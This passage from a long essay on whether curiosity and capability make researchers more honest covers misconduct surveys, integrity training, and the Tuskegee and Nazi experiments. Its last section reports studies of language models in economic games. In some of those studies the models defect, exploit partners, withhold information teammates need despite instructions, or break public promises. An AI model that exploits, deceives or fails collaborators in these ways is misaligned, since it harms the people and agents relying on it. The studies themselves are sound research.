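The share of researchers who admit to unfair reviewing depends heavily on whether they are asked about doing it at all or doing it frequently. In Denmark, 26% of researchers admitted having written an unfairly biased review of someone else's manuscript. In the Dutch survey, 0.8% said they frequently reviewed manuscripts, grant applications or colleagues unfairly. Many more reviewers are unfair occasionally than habitually, so the two populations could easily be equally honest.

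Schneider and colleagues estimate the prevalence of a practice by multiplying the share of researchers who use it by how often they use it. For example, 64% of the Danish researchers admitted citing their own work too much, but the estimated prevalence falls to 26% once frequency is included. The team interprets this as roughly one recent publication in four. Most scientists use some questionable practices, but few seem to use the same one every time.

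The introduction to the questions may also affect the answers. *Researchers on research integrity*, a survey of European and American researchers, told participants that these practices "might happen unintentionally" and were not misconduct. That probably makes people more willing to admit to them, but it also makes an admission weaker evidence of dishonesty.

Some of these breaches are kindly meant. Naming authors who had not contributed enough was among the practices that researchers in Portugal most often admitted to. Adding a struggling colleague to a paper this way misleads readers, but it may save the colleague's job. Others are plainly unkind. In Denmark, 11% of researchers admitted denying authorship to a collaborator who deserved it and 10% admitted taking other researchers' unpublished ideas, while 15% of Dutch researchers often failed to supervise junior colleagues properly. A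 total score for questionable practices combines all of these, so it is a poor measure of how considerate someone is.

### What predicts misconduct

Researchers who feel more pressure to publish report more questionable practices. In the Dutch survey, one extra standard deviation of publication pressure was associated with 22% higher odds of frequently using at least one such practice, equivalent to the share of researchers rising from 51% to about 56%. For fabrication and falsification, the estimated increase in the odds was 9%, with a margin of error from 25% lower to 59% higher, so the survey can't show whether pressure matters for serious misconduct.

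Even the link between pressure and lesser breaches may not be causal. Schneider and colleagues found the same link and suggest that researchers who have cut corners may blame the pressure afterwards.

The chance of getting caught seems to matter more for serious misconduct. For each standard deviation increase in how likely Dutch researchers thought reviewers were to notice breaches, their odds of having fabricated or falsified anything were 37% lower. That is equivalent to a drop from 8.3% of researchers to about 5.4%. If fear of detection is the reason, these scientists are being prudent, much like the players who cooperate because their partners can retaliate. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who get away with fraud learn that reviewers miss it. The survey tested ten such scales against misconduct, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong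 about 9% of the time.

Researchers who are more committed to scientific norms are less likely to commit either kind of breach. These norms, set out by the sociologist Robert Merton, include universalism (judging a claim without regard to who makes it), communalism (sharing findings) and organised scepticism (testing every claim, including one's own). In the Dutch survey, each extra standard deviation of commitment to the norms was associated with 12% lower odds of frequent questionable practices and 21% lower odds of fabrication or falsification, though the second result is only just significant. Brooker found that universalism and organised scepticism were at least as closely linked to researchers' conduct as publication pressure was.

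In the survey in Portugal, researchers who considered questionable practices more serious reported fewer of them. The standardised coefficient was −0.35, which is on roughly the same scale as a correlation and is stronger than the link between moral opinions and conduct among ethics professors and their colleagues. Part of the difference may arise because Entradas and colleagues combined answers about 12 practices, which evens out some of the noise in single answers. People also find excuses for what they already do, so a researcher who regularly cites papers without reading them may have come to think that it isn't serious.

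Scientists who endorse a norm don't always follow it. The Dutch researchers scored an average of 6.1 out of 7 for their own commitment to scientific norms, but half of them reported frequent questionable practices. They rated their peers' adherence to these norms at only 4.2 out of 7. If people aim to be about as good as those around them, as Schwitzgebel suggests, this low opinion of colleagues could weaken their own conduct. Consistent with this, researchers who thought better of their peers were slightly less likely to report frequent questionable practices.

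Researchers with longer careers generally report fewer questionable practices, as in Denmark and in Brooker's survey. In a Dutch survey, doctoral students and junior researchers had 16% higher odds of frequent breaches than postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors. We would expect this pattern if scientific experience made people more honest. But established professors also have safer jobs, more of a reputation to protect and possibly less willingness to confess, and some junior researchers who broke the rules may have left the profession. Entradas and colleagues also cite a survey in which junior researchers admitted to more breaches than senior ones in Europe but fewer in the United States. The Dutch survey found no clear difference between ranks in fabrication and falsification.

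Fanelli found more misconduct in surveys of medical researchers than in other surveys, after allowing for differences in method. This is troubling because false medical results can directly hurt people. If concern for others keeps scientists honest, medical researchers should have a particularly strong reason not to falsify. The Dutch estimate was also highest in the life and medical sciences, at 10.4%, though the differences between fields were not significant. Drug companies' money may create more temptation, or medical researchers may be more aware of misconduct and readier to report it.

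### Character and motives

Researchers have studied whether people who commit misconduct are unusually selfish. *A model of the interrelationship between research ethics and research integrity* cites work by DuBois and colleagues suggesting that narcissism plays a part. Tijdink and colleagues argued that Machiavellianism may be a risk factor for misbehaviour among scientists, but Schneider's team points out that the supporting associations were fairly weak. Neither trait could explain practices that nine in ten researchers admit to.

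More ordinary traits also have small effects. In the Danish survey, conscientiousness was the personality trait most clearly linked to fewer questionable practices. Across the four kinds of research, people who scored one standard deviation higher on it had prevalence scores 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points lower, where typical scores were 11% to 14%. Agreeableness had a smaller effect. Neither Schneider's survey nor Brooker's measured honesty-humility, the trait that best predicts honesty in laboratory cheating tasks.

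Brooker also asked researchers what motivates them. Those who wanted fame, esteem or social and political influence reported more questionable practices (a standardised coefficient of 0.11), and those who wanted to improve the quality and impact of their research reported fewer (−0.11). Wanting a higher salary or a promotion made no clear difference by itself. The link between wanting to improve research and reporting fewer questionable practices could partly reflect self-flattery, because people who describe themselves as devoted to quality may also understate their misconduct.

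None of this measures curiosity. The closest measure in Brooker's survey is how strongly researchers want to disprove theories and findings, including their own, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists should try to do. Researchers with a stronger wish to do this reported slightly fewer questionable practices (−0.06) and had 15% lower odds of using any of them frequently. A wish to confirm theories made no significant difference. Trying to prove oneself wrong is a good sign of caring about the truth, but a person can enjoy disproving other people's theories without being especially curious about the world.

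Openness to experience is a similarly weak predictor. Its coefficient in Brooker's survey was −0.08. In Denmark, on a set of practices relevant to every field, each standard deviation of openness was associated with a prevalence score 0.9 percentage points lower, but the result in the other four countries was too imprecise to show whether there was any effect. These links are about as weak as those between openness and behaviour in games and cheating tasks. Both surveys measured openness with only two items, neither of which asks about curiosity. Most scientists also rate themselves as very open, so they may differ too little in openness for its effects to show clearly.

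One large survey did ask scientists about intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake. *Reflecting on motivations* (Heuritsch, 2023) reports answers from 3,509 astronomers, a good group to study because astronomy offers few commercial rewards and attracts people who are curious about the universe. The survey compared their motives with how much misconduct they had seen around them, not with their own misconduct. An astronomer who loves the subject might notice less misconduct because her colleagues behave better, or because she pays less attention to them.

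No study seems to have measured curiosity and personal misconduct in the same scientists. A survey like the Dutch one could do this by adding a curiosity questionnaire. It would need to separate interest curiosity from deprivation curiosity, because the two might have opposite effects. Scientists with high interest curiosity enjoy exploring, so they have little reason to fear a failed experiment. Deprivation curiosity makes not knowing uncomfortable, which may tempt scientists to accept a false answer.

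### Does integrity training work?

Many universities and funders expect researchers to take courses on the rules of honest research. These courses are meant to improve conduct through knowledge, but there is little evidence that they succeed. Fanelli concluded in 2009 that there was little evidence that trained researchers were any less inclined to commit misconduct.

Most evaluations of these courses have not measured conduct. Test scores can show whether participants paid attention, but someone who knows what counts as falsification can still falsify data. Expertise in dishonesty is evidently no safeguard either, if Harvard was right that Francesca Gino, who studied dishonesty, committed research misconduct.

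Kalichman asked research integrity officers which good practices had been missing when misconduct occurred. Nazarovets reports that many of the researchers involved had already completed ethics training. The officers found a lack of good supervision, mentoring, oversight and record-keeping.

This shows that training doesn't always prevent misconduct, but not that it is useless. Suppose 90% of researchers take a course that halves their risk. The trained researchers would still commit about 82% of all misconduct because there are so many of them. To find out whether the course works, we would have to know how often untrained researchers commit misconduct.

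Training could also bias the surveys used to evaluate it. As integrity training expanded over the years, fewer scientists admitted to misconduct in surveys, but reports of misconduct by colleagues stayed about as common. Fanelli suggests that scientists may have become less willing to admit misconduct but no less likely to commit it. If so, surveys taken before and after a course could show an improvement even if the course only taught people which answers look bad.

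An experiment could avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing who takes a course first and then auditing everyone's data. It would have to be large, because serious misconduct is uncommon. If 2% of researchers normally falsified something during the study and the course halved that, the experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if auditors discovered every case. Lesser breaches, such as failing to report an experiment that didn't work, would be easier to study because they are common and often leave traces in laboratory records.

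Informal teaching may matter as much as courses, and it can do harm. In a Dutch study, Gopalakrishna and colleagues distinguished responsible mentoring, which encourages good research practice, from "survival" mentoring, which teaches researchers how to get by in a competitive profession. Researchers who had received more responsible mentoring had lower average scores for questionable practices, while those who had received more survival mentoring had higher ones. These differences were tiny, and neither kind of mentoring was linked to fabrication or falsification. An earlier American study by Anderson and colleagues also found that some kinds of mentoring were associated with better behaviour and others with worse.

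A scientist's research group may have more influence on conduct than any single lesson. In Denmark, researchers who thought their workplace took quality and integrity seriously reported fewer questionable practices, and this link was about as strong as the link between publication pressure and questionable practices. Nazarovets cites a study by Haven and colleagues in which researchers' views of their working climate explained more of the variation in misbehaviour than their career stage or field did. All of these studies rely on self-reports of both surroundings and conduct, so someone who is generally satisfied may give favourable answers about both.

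### Are scientists more honest than other people?

Even a perfect measure of misconduct would not show whether science makes people honest. If 2% of scientists falsify data, similar people in the same position might do so far more often or far less. None of these surveys included a comparison group of non-scientists, and it would have been hard to include one, because people in most other jobs have no research data to fabricate.

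Comparing the Dutch estimate of 8.3% with the 26% of people who were prepared to lie in the pooled die-roll studies can't show which group is more honest. A participant who lies about a die risks nothing and gains a small sum, whereas a scientist who fabricates data could make or lose a career. The scientist also has three years of opportunities, and the survey counts her only if she confesses. Some of these differences would raise the scientists' figure relative to the participants', and others would lower it.

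Giving scientists and other people the same cheating task would be fairer. *Beyond attention*, a study of how the drug methylphenidate affects honesty, used a suitable task in which each person privately rolled a die 25 times, with an even chance each time of winning tokens worth £1. If 100 scientists and 100 other people did this, each group would report 2,500 rolls, and luck would rarely move an honest group's share of wins more than two percentage points from 50%.

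No published study seems to have compared scientists with similar non-scientists in this way. Scientists are more able and better educated than most people, and the Israeli soldiers with higher test scores lied less about their dice rolls, so scientists might look more honest even if science had nothing to do with it. A good comparison would use people of similar ability, age and income, such as engineers or lawyers. To separate the effects of selection and training, researchers could test students before they start a doctorate and again when they finish, alongside equally able students who took other jobs.

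Such a task would still measure honesty about money, but honesty about evidence matters most in science. Some people might cheat an experimenter out of a few pounds but never invent a measurement, because they care about the measurement, while others might be scrupulous with money and careless with inconvenient data. A better experiment would also ask both groups to report an observation that contradicted a prediction they had staked their reputation on.

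## Historical cases of research that harmed people

Some scientists have reported their results honestly but got them by deceiving, injuring or killing the people they studied. If the desire to know drove even one of them, then a very curious person can still do great harm.

Historical cases can't show how often researchers harm people, because historians write about research scandals and few write about the thousands of studies in which curious scientists treated everyone decently. But cases can provide better evidence about motives than questionnaires do, because the people involved often explained their plans in letters they never expected outsiders to read.

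### The syphilis study at Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began studying the effects of untreated syphilis on black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It recruited 399 men with the disease and 201 without it, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* by the CDC, the federal health agency that later took charge of the study. The doctors told the men they were getting treatment for "bad blood", a local name for syphilis and several other ailments.

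Brandt (1978), in *Racism and Research*, used the doctors' letters to reconstruct the deception in the Tuskegee syphilis study. The doctors gave most of the infected men a mercury ointment that didn't work. They also advertised a spinal tap, which was painful and only diagnostic, as a "special free treatment". The study was supposed to last six months, but in 1933 the doctors decided to follow the men until they died, because only autopsies would settle what the disease had done. One of them, O. C. Wenger, wrote that "we have no further interest in these patients until they die". The doctors offered to pay for the men's funerals in order to secure the bodies.

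The doctors also worked to keep the men from getting treatment elsewhere. In 1934 they asked local physicians not to treat the men. When the army drafted several of the men in 1941 and told them to start treatment, the Service gave the draft board 256 names to exempt from treatment, and the board agreed. Penicillin became the standard treatment during the 1940s, but the study never offered it. By 1952 almost 30% of the men had obtained some penicillin on their own, though only 7.5% had received an adequate dose.

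In 1969 a CDC committee considered ending the Tuskegee syphilis study but decided to continue it. The study ended in 1972, after the press reported it. At that point 74 of the infected men were still alive, and syphilis had directly killed at least 28 and perhaps more than 100. The survivors and families later received a $10 million settlement, and President Clinton apologised in 1997.

Curiosity was clearly one motive for the study. Taliaferro Clark, who proposed it, saw an "unusual opportunity" in a county where so many people had untreated syphilis, and another doctor expected to learn "many interesting facts" by following the men longer. As late as 1969, a doctor on the committee urged his colleagues to take advantage of a study they would never be able to repeat. None of the letters Brandt quotes suggests that anyone wanted the men to suffer.

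But racism determined whom the doctors were willing to study in this way. They assumed that black people were promiscuous and wouldn't seek treatment, so they thought leaving them untreated would change nothing. Brandt concludes that the researchers regarded the men as less than human.

The doctors were also rather careless, which casts doubt on their passion for the truth. They seem never to have written a formal protocol. They gave some of the younger men small doses of an effective drug, and they moved men in the comparison group who caught syphilis to the infected group. In 1969 a CDC official wrote that nothing learned from the study would prevent or cure a single case of infectious syphilis, but still recommended continuing it. Curiosity helps explain why the study began, but bureaucratic habit may better explain why it lasted 40 years.

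### Nazi medical experiments

In 1946 and 1947, American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 people, 20 of them doctors, for crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. They convicted 16 and sentenced seven of them to death. The court could try only people the Allies had caught, so the trial covered only some of the crimes.

Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues (2016), in *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*, searched archives and compensation files to identify all the victims. They confirmed 15,754 and found another 12,005 possible victims they could not yet confirm. The confirmed victims include 2,956 people whose bodies researchers used, mostly after the regime had murdered them as psychiatric patients or executed them. Another 383 died during experiments, and 781 died afterwards from their injuries or because the perpetrators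 killed them, in some cases to stop them from testifying. Most victims survived, many with lasting disabilities. Some went through several experiments. For example, doctors infected Leon Michałowski, a Polish priest, with malaria in August 1942 and subjected him to a freezing experiment that October.

Much of this research had military aims. Doctors at Dachau exposed prisoners to extreme cold and low air pressure, sometimes until they died, and tested ways to make seawater drinkable. A doctor may want to know how long an airman can survive in icy water only to help win a war, which isn't curiosity in the sense of wanting information for its own sake. From late 1942, racial aims became more prominent, as when Horst Schumann used X-rays to sterilise Jewish prisoners at Auschwitz.

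Claus Schilling, whom a different court tried, seems to have been more curious. His malaria research at Dachau had 1,091 confirmed victims. He tried to continue it after the camp's liberation, and at his trial he asked permission to go on with volunteers. By then the work could no longer serve the German army or the Nazi state, so his efforts are hard to explain unless he wanted to finish the research. He may also have wanted credit for a cure, and a man facing execution has reason to present himself as useful. His request for volunteers suggests that he had no particular wish to hurt anyone and had used prisoners because he could.

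Some brain researchers seem to have had similar motives. Julius Hallervorden studied about 700 brains of patients murdered under the Nazi regime's "euthanasia" programme. *Historical review*, a short history of German neurology, attributes such work to "scientific optimism and scientific greed". The regime killed the patients for ideological reasons, and the researchers took advantage of the killings. Clark had similarly called the untreated syphilis around Tuskegee a "ready-made situation".

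*The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) rejects the idea that Nazi medicine was mostly pseudoscience. Some of the most brutal experiments followed a recognisable scientific logic, and Weindling and colleagues point out that prestigious institutions supported coerced research. This makes it harder to defend curiosity by arguing that the experimenters did not care about the truth.

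### Doctors in the Nazi party

These researchers belonged to the medical profession, which supported the regime unusually strongly. Czech and colleagues report that a larger share of its members joined the Nazi party and its affiliated organizations than in any other profession. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the share at roughly half of all German doctors between 1933 and 1945.

Comparisons with the general population can exaggerate how much more likely doctors were to join the Nazi Party. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, digitised nearly all the surviving membership cards and found that about one in six German adults joined. Doctors were three times as likely to join as adults in general, but both doctors and party members were overwhelmingly men. If every member had been a man, about one in three men would have joined,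 and doctors would have been only one and a half times as likely to join as other men. The true ratio is between one and a half and three.

Doctors were also over-represented in the SS, the party's elite paramilitary force. Bosshart and colleagues found that SS members were better educated than other party members and disproportionately worked in academic, legal or medical jobs. Educated people still joined the regime's most extreme organisation, though the SS also selected for education in its higher ranks.

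*The Nazification of German physicians, 1918-1937* attributes doctors' enthusiasm for the Nazi Party mainly to money and status. Many doctors were struggling financially, and the party offered them better incomes and the jobs of the Jewish colleagues it drove out. It also flattered doctors by claiming that biology could solve social problems. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* (2012) adds obedience to authority, belief in eugenics and an interest in biomedical research. The "early" in its title is questionable, since only about 6% of doctors seem to have joined before Hitler took power in 1933. This low figure suggests opportunism more than long-held conviction, though many convinced supporters may have waited until joining was safe.

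Fear is a weaker explanation for what doctors went on to do, because the regime rarely punished those who refused to take part in its medical crimes. Interest in research is a plausible motive for some, but most doctors treated patients and did no research. If curiosity mattered, medical researchers should have joined more often than family doctors of the same age and income. The membership figures show that medical knowledge did not protect doctors from Nazism, but without such a comparison they don't show that the desire for knowledge attracted doctors to it.

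### Scientists and officials who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb effort, he asked to leave. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds at that point. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

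Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of the German threat. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the reason they gave most often for staying was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to see whether the bomb would work as their calculations predicted, and put off any debate about its use until after the test. Others stayed because they thought the bomb would save American lives or because they feared for their careers. Rotblat adds that all of these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

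Rotblat's account is unusually direct testimony that curiosity can compete with moral concern, though he was writing 40 years later about other people's motives. Curiosity may also have sounded like a more respectable reason for staying than ambition. Rotblat himself remained a scientist but chose questions whose answers he expected to help people.

Other scientists objected from inside the project. In June 1945, seven scientists at its Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, urged the government in the Franck Report to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before considering its use on Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy other countries' trust in America and start a nuclear arms race. Their expertise helped them foresee the danger, because they knew that no country could keep the underlying physics secret for long. But a few days later,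 four physicists with similar expertise, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.

Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, was a Public Health Service employee in San Francisco, not one of the study's scientists. Stobbe (2024) recounts in *Tuskegee syphilis study whistleblower dies at age 86* that he overheard a colleague talking about the study and looked into it. In 1966 he wrote to the CDC to object. Officials summoned him to Atlanta, reprimanded him, and repeatedly rejected his call to treat the men. In 1972 he gave documents to an Associated Press reporter, whose story led the study to end within about four months.

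Buxtun had to be curious enough to find out more, much like the players who chose to learn how their decisions would affect a stranger. His next steps depended on how he reacted to what he found. His Jewish father had brought the family out of Nazi-occupied Czechoslovakia, and Buxtun compared the study with the Nazi experiments from the start. When asked years later where he had found the moral strength to speak out, he attributed his actions to stupidity instead.

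### Whether better knowledge would have prevented the harm

When the Tuskegee doctors learned within months that some of their assumptions were wrong, they responded by extending the study. They had expected 35% of the people they tested to have syphilis, but found 20%. More people than expected had already sought treatment, and the men were so eager for care that almost none dropped out. The Tuskegee records therefore allow a fairly direct test of the objection that these researchers were ignorant, and that people who understood race, disease or morality better would have behaved differently.

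They also knew that treatment worked. Joseph Moore, one of America's leading syphilis experts, wrote in his 1933 textbook that treating latent syphilis reduced the risk of progression, relapse or death from 25–30% to about 5%. Yet Moore advised the Tuskegee study and thought it would be "of immense value". He wrongly believed that syphilis in black people was almost a different disease. But the study's first report, in 1936, showed that the disease was badly harming these men, with signs of illness in about 84% of those with syphilis and 39% of those without it. In 1950 Wenger acknowledged that the study had shortened the men's lives, but it continued for another 22 years.

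The study's doctors blocked treatment in the 1930s, when their own textbooks recommended it. Some defenders of the study have argued that penicillin would have come too late to help the men, and that the men were lucky to avoid the toxic earlier drugs. Even if the defenders were right about penicillin, this doesn't excuse blocking treatment in the 1930s.

False beliefs mattered more in Germany, where doctors sterilised between 310,000 and 350,000 people whom they labelled genetically inferior. A better understanding of genetics might have weakened the case for that policy, but it would not have weakened the case for the freezing experiments, which could help German airmen only if prisoners' bodies responded to cold as airmen's did. The experimenters relied on that similarity but did not see it as a reason to stop.

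Doctors also had moral instruction available, since the German government had issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent for experiments on people. Under the Nazis, according to Czech and colleagues, doctors adopted an ethics that put the health of the German people above everything else and didn't count Jews and many others as part of that people. These doctors were evidently able to study ethics and still reach a monstrous conclusion, though a follower of Socrates can insist that they didn't really know right from wrong.

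Knowledge did help end the Tuskegee study, once it reached people who were appalled by the study. Doctors had been publishing papers about it since 1936, some with "untreated syphilis" in the title, and hardly any medical readers objected. Newspaper readers learned much the same facts in 1972, and the study ended that year. Hume would have expected the effect of the facts to depend on what people already cared about.

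### Where the rules came from

The Nuremberg judges set out ten principles, now known as the Nuremberg Code, for experiments on people. The first makes voluntary consent essential. Others require researchers to avoid unnecessary suffering, keep the risk in proportion to the importance of the problem, and let subjects stop when they can't go on. The code had little effect at Tuskegee, where the study continued for 25 years after the verdict. Federal scientists did not think their work resembled the Nazi experiments, even after Buxtun made the comparison.

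The scandal over Tuskegee led to more effective rules. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which set up a national commission on research ethics and required ethics committees to review much federally funded research. In 1979 the commission published the Belmont Report, which based the rules on three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, and beneficence requires researchers to weigh the risks against the benefits. Justice requires a fair choice of subjects, so that poor or powerless people don't bear the risks of research that mainly benefits others.

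Scientists did contribute to these rules. Two doctors who advised the prosecution at Nuremberg helped write the code, and the physiologist Claude Bernard had written in 1865 that doctors must never perform a harmful experiment on a person, however useful to science. But wanting to understand syphilis gives a researcher little reason to ask for consent and some reason not to, since men who knew the truth would have gone elsewhere for treatment. Bernard was concerned for the patient, and it took judges, journalists and legislators to impose protections on researchers who didn't share that concern. American rules now require every ethics committee to include at least one member who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution.

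## Whether more capable AI systems behave more kindly

Researchers can also test AI systems directly. Since 2025, several teams have had language models play the games that economists use with human volunteers. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Grok, learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. The researchers describe a game to the model, ask what it chooses, and count how often it cooperates.

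A student in a dictator game gives up real money, but a model can't spend its points, so it loses nothing by giving them away. The games show what a model does when someone describes a conflict of interests to it. That matters if people let it negotiate for them or manage a shared budget, but it is weaker evidence of concern for others than a person giving away real money.

### Reasoning models in 2025

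The first studies compared ordinary models, which answer at once, with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and do much better at mathematics and planning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested four pairs of models on one-off games, played 100 times each. In the public goods game, each of four players contributed all or none of their 100 points to a pot that doubled. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give the partner 200.

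| Model | Contributed to the public good | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 96% | 95% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI, reasoning) | 20% | 16% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 100% | 96% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28% |
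| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 99% | 100% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning switched on | 93% | 96% | 32% |

The reasoning version was less generous in all 12 comparisons. But only the Claude comparisons used a single model with and without reasoning, and in those, cooperation dropped slightly. The other pairs are separate models, so other differences in training could explain the gap.

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before choosing. With 15 steps, its contributions to the public good fell from 96% to 33%. The model generated the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest".

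The study takes its title from David Rand's work on hurried and unhurried people. Kvarven's team found that the effect in people was only one or two percentage points, while GPT-4o and o1 differed by 76. Li and Shirado suggest, but didn't test, that developers had rewarded models for sociable answers, whereas reasoning techniques descend partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Alternatively, reasoning models may treat the game as an exam question, as economics students may do.

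Reasoning did not help o1 in the repeated game either. Groups of four o1 models cooperated about 20% of the time over ten rounds and earned less than a fifth of what groups of GPT-4o earned. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by exploiting them, but the partners cooperated less as the game went on. The abler students at Warwick had learned to avoid losing their partners' cooperation this way.

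In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens a round, and the pot grew by 60% before players shared it. Players could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Among the ordinary models, Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment (18.3), and the other three contributed about 14 or 15. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. One of them, o1-mini, gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and wrote in one round that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

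More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. The team ran o3-mini at three reasoning settings, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure is uncertain because it comes from a single run in which most contributions were either very high or very low.

### Newer models

Studies from 2026 don't support the idea that reasoning generally makes models selfish. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% to 40% of the time with or without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

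*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) reports a similar result for 41 freely downloadable models playing six games. Each model received a score from 0 (the best choice for the group) to 1 (purely selfish play). Reasoning versions scored 0.02 higher on average, with a margin of error from −0.07 to +0.11.

Some apparent selfishness in older models may have been confusion. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Older models without reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time, while three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) always cooperated.

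The same three models played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against a computer script. They cooperated in 91% of rounds when the script was generous and 18% when it was exploitative. Overall, they cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, while the older models ranged from 43% (GPT-4o) to 57% (Claude 3.5).

The last round is more revealing because the partner can no longer retaliate. Against a generous script, Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the researchers had described the partner as cooperative, but did so less reliably if they had described it as competitive. All three models are highly capable and cooperated about equally often overall, but GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had cooperated to avoid retaliation, which can't explain Claude's cooperation in the last round.

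Affonso found the same contrast in ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Affonso thinks Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may instead fail to apply the logic of a final round. But over all rounds, Opus cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and only 4.5% after its partner had defected.

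### Larger and smaller models in one family

Developers usually sell each model family in several sizes, built in similar ways, so comparing sizes within a family tests capability more fairly than comparing companies. Kumar and colleagues gave each family its own baseline and found that, within a family, models ten times larger scored about 0.06 closer to the group's best choice. This effect is small, and the typical difference between families was larger, at 0.08.

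Affonso found much bigger gaps. The small Claude models cooperated 39% to 40% of the time and the large ones 69% to 72%. But most small models also played against each other, while the large ones met only fixed strategies. If a model copies its partners, its cooperation rate depends on who they are. A model following Opus's rule would cooperate about 71% of the time with partners who cooperated in 75% of rounds, and about 40% of the time with partners who cooperated in 40% of rounds. The different opponents could therefore explain the entire gap between the Claude models, but not the low rate of GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had.

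Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the conflict of interests. Ten copies of a model had tasks that each required four pieces of information, which other copies often held. Their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by passing on information. Even so, groups of o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would, while groups of the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. Across eight models, the correlation between capability and performance was 0.16, but with so few models, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

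Yadav's team then automated the requests, so that groups could fall short mainly by not passing on information. The difference between o3 and o3-mini almost disappeared, at 15% and 17% of perfect play. Both exceeded 90% when the team automated the replies instead, so they could do the work but often withheld what others needed. In people, greater reflection went with more giving when the giver lost nothing by it, but these two models often failed to help under the same condition, even when instructed to.

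A third kind of evidence comes from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), in which models made public promises about their choices in a game. The table includes how often they told lies that left both themselves and the group worse off.

| Family | Measure | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 and 4.6 | Cooperation (Affonso) | 39–40% | 69–72% |
| GPT-5 series | Cooperation (Affonso) | 2% (Nano), 6% (Mini) | 48% (GPT-5.4) |
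| Gemini 2.5 | Share of perfect play with automatic requests (Yadav and colleagues) | 86% (Flash) | 99% (Pro) |
| o3 | Share of perfect play with automatic requests (Yadav and colleagues) | 17% (o3-mini) | 15% (o3) |
| GPT-5 | Lies that hurt everyone (*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*) | 4% (Nano), 5% (Mini) | 3% |
| Qwen3 | Lies that hurt everyone (*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*) | 10% | 11% |

Larger models mostly match or outperform smaller ones. Better comprehension could explain some of their advantage, since a model that misunderstands a game will sometimes harm the group by accident.

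### What developers train models to do

Even a strong correlation between capability and good behaviour would not show that one causes the other. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to give answers they consider helpful and harmless. The companies with the most capable models also put a lot of effort into this training. The training could therefore produce a correlation between capability and kindness, just as household wealth can produce one between test scores and charitable giving.

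Affonso's results suggest that the developer matters more than capability. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it reasoned. Successive models generally become more capable, but they became less cooperative at OpenAI and more cooperative at Google. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% (GPT-4o) to 39% (GPT-4.1) and then 6% (GPT-5). Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% (version 2.0) to 29% (2.5) and then 57% (3).

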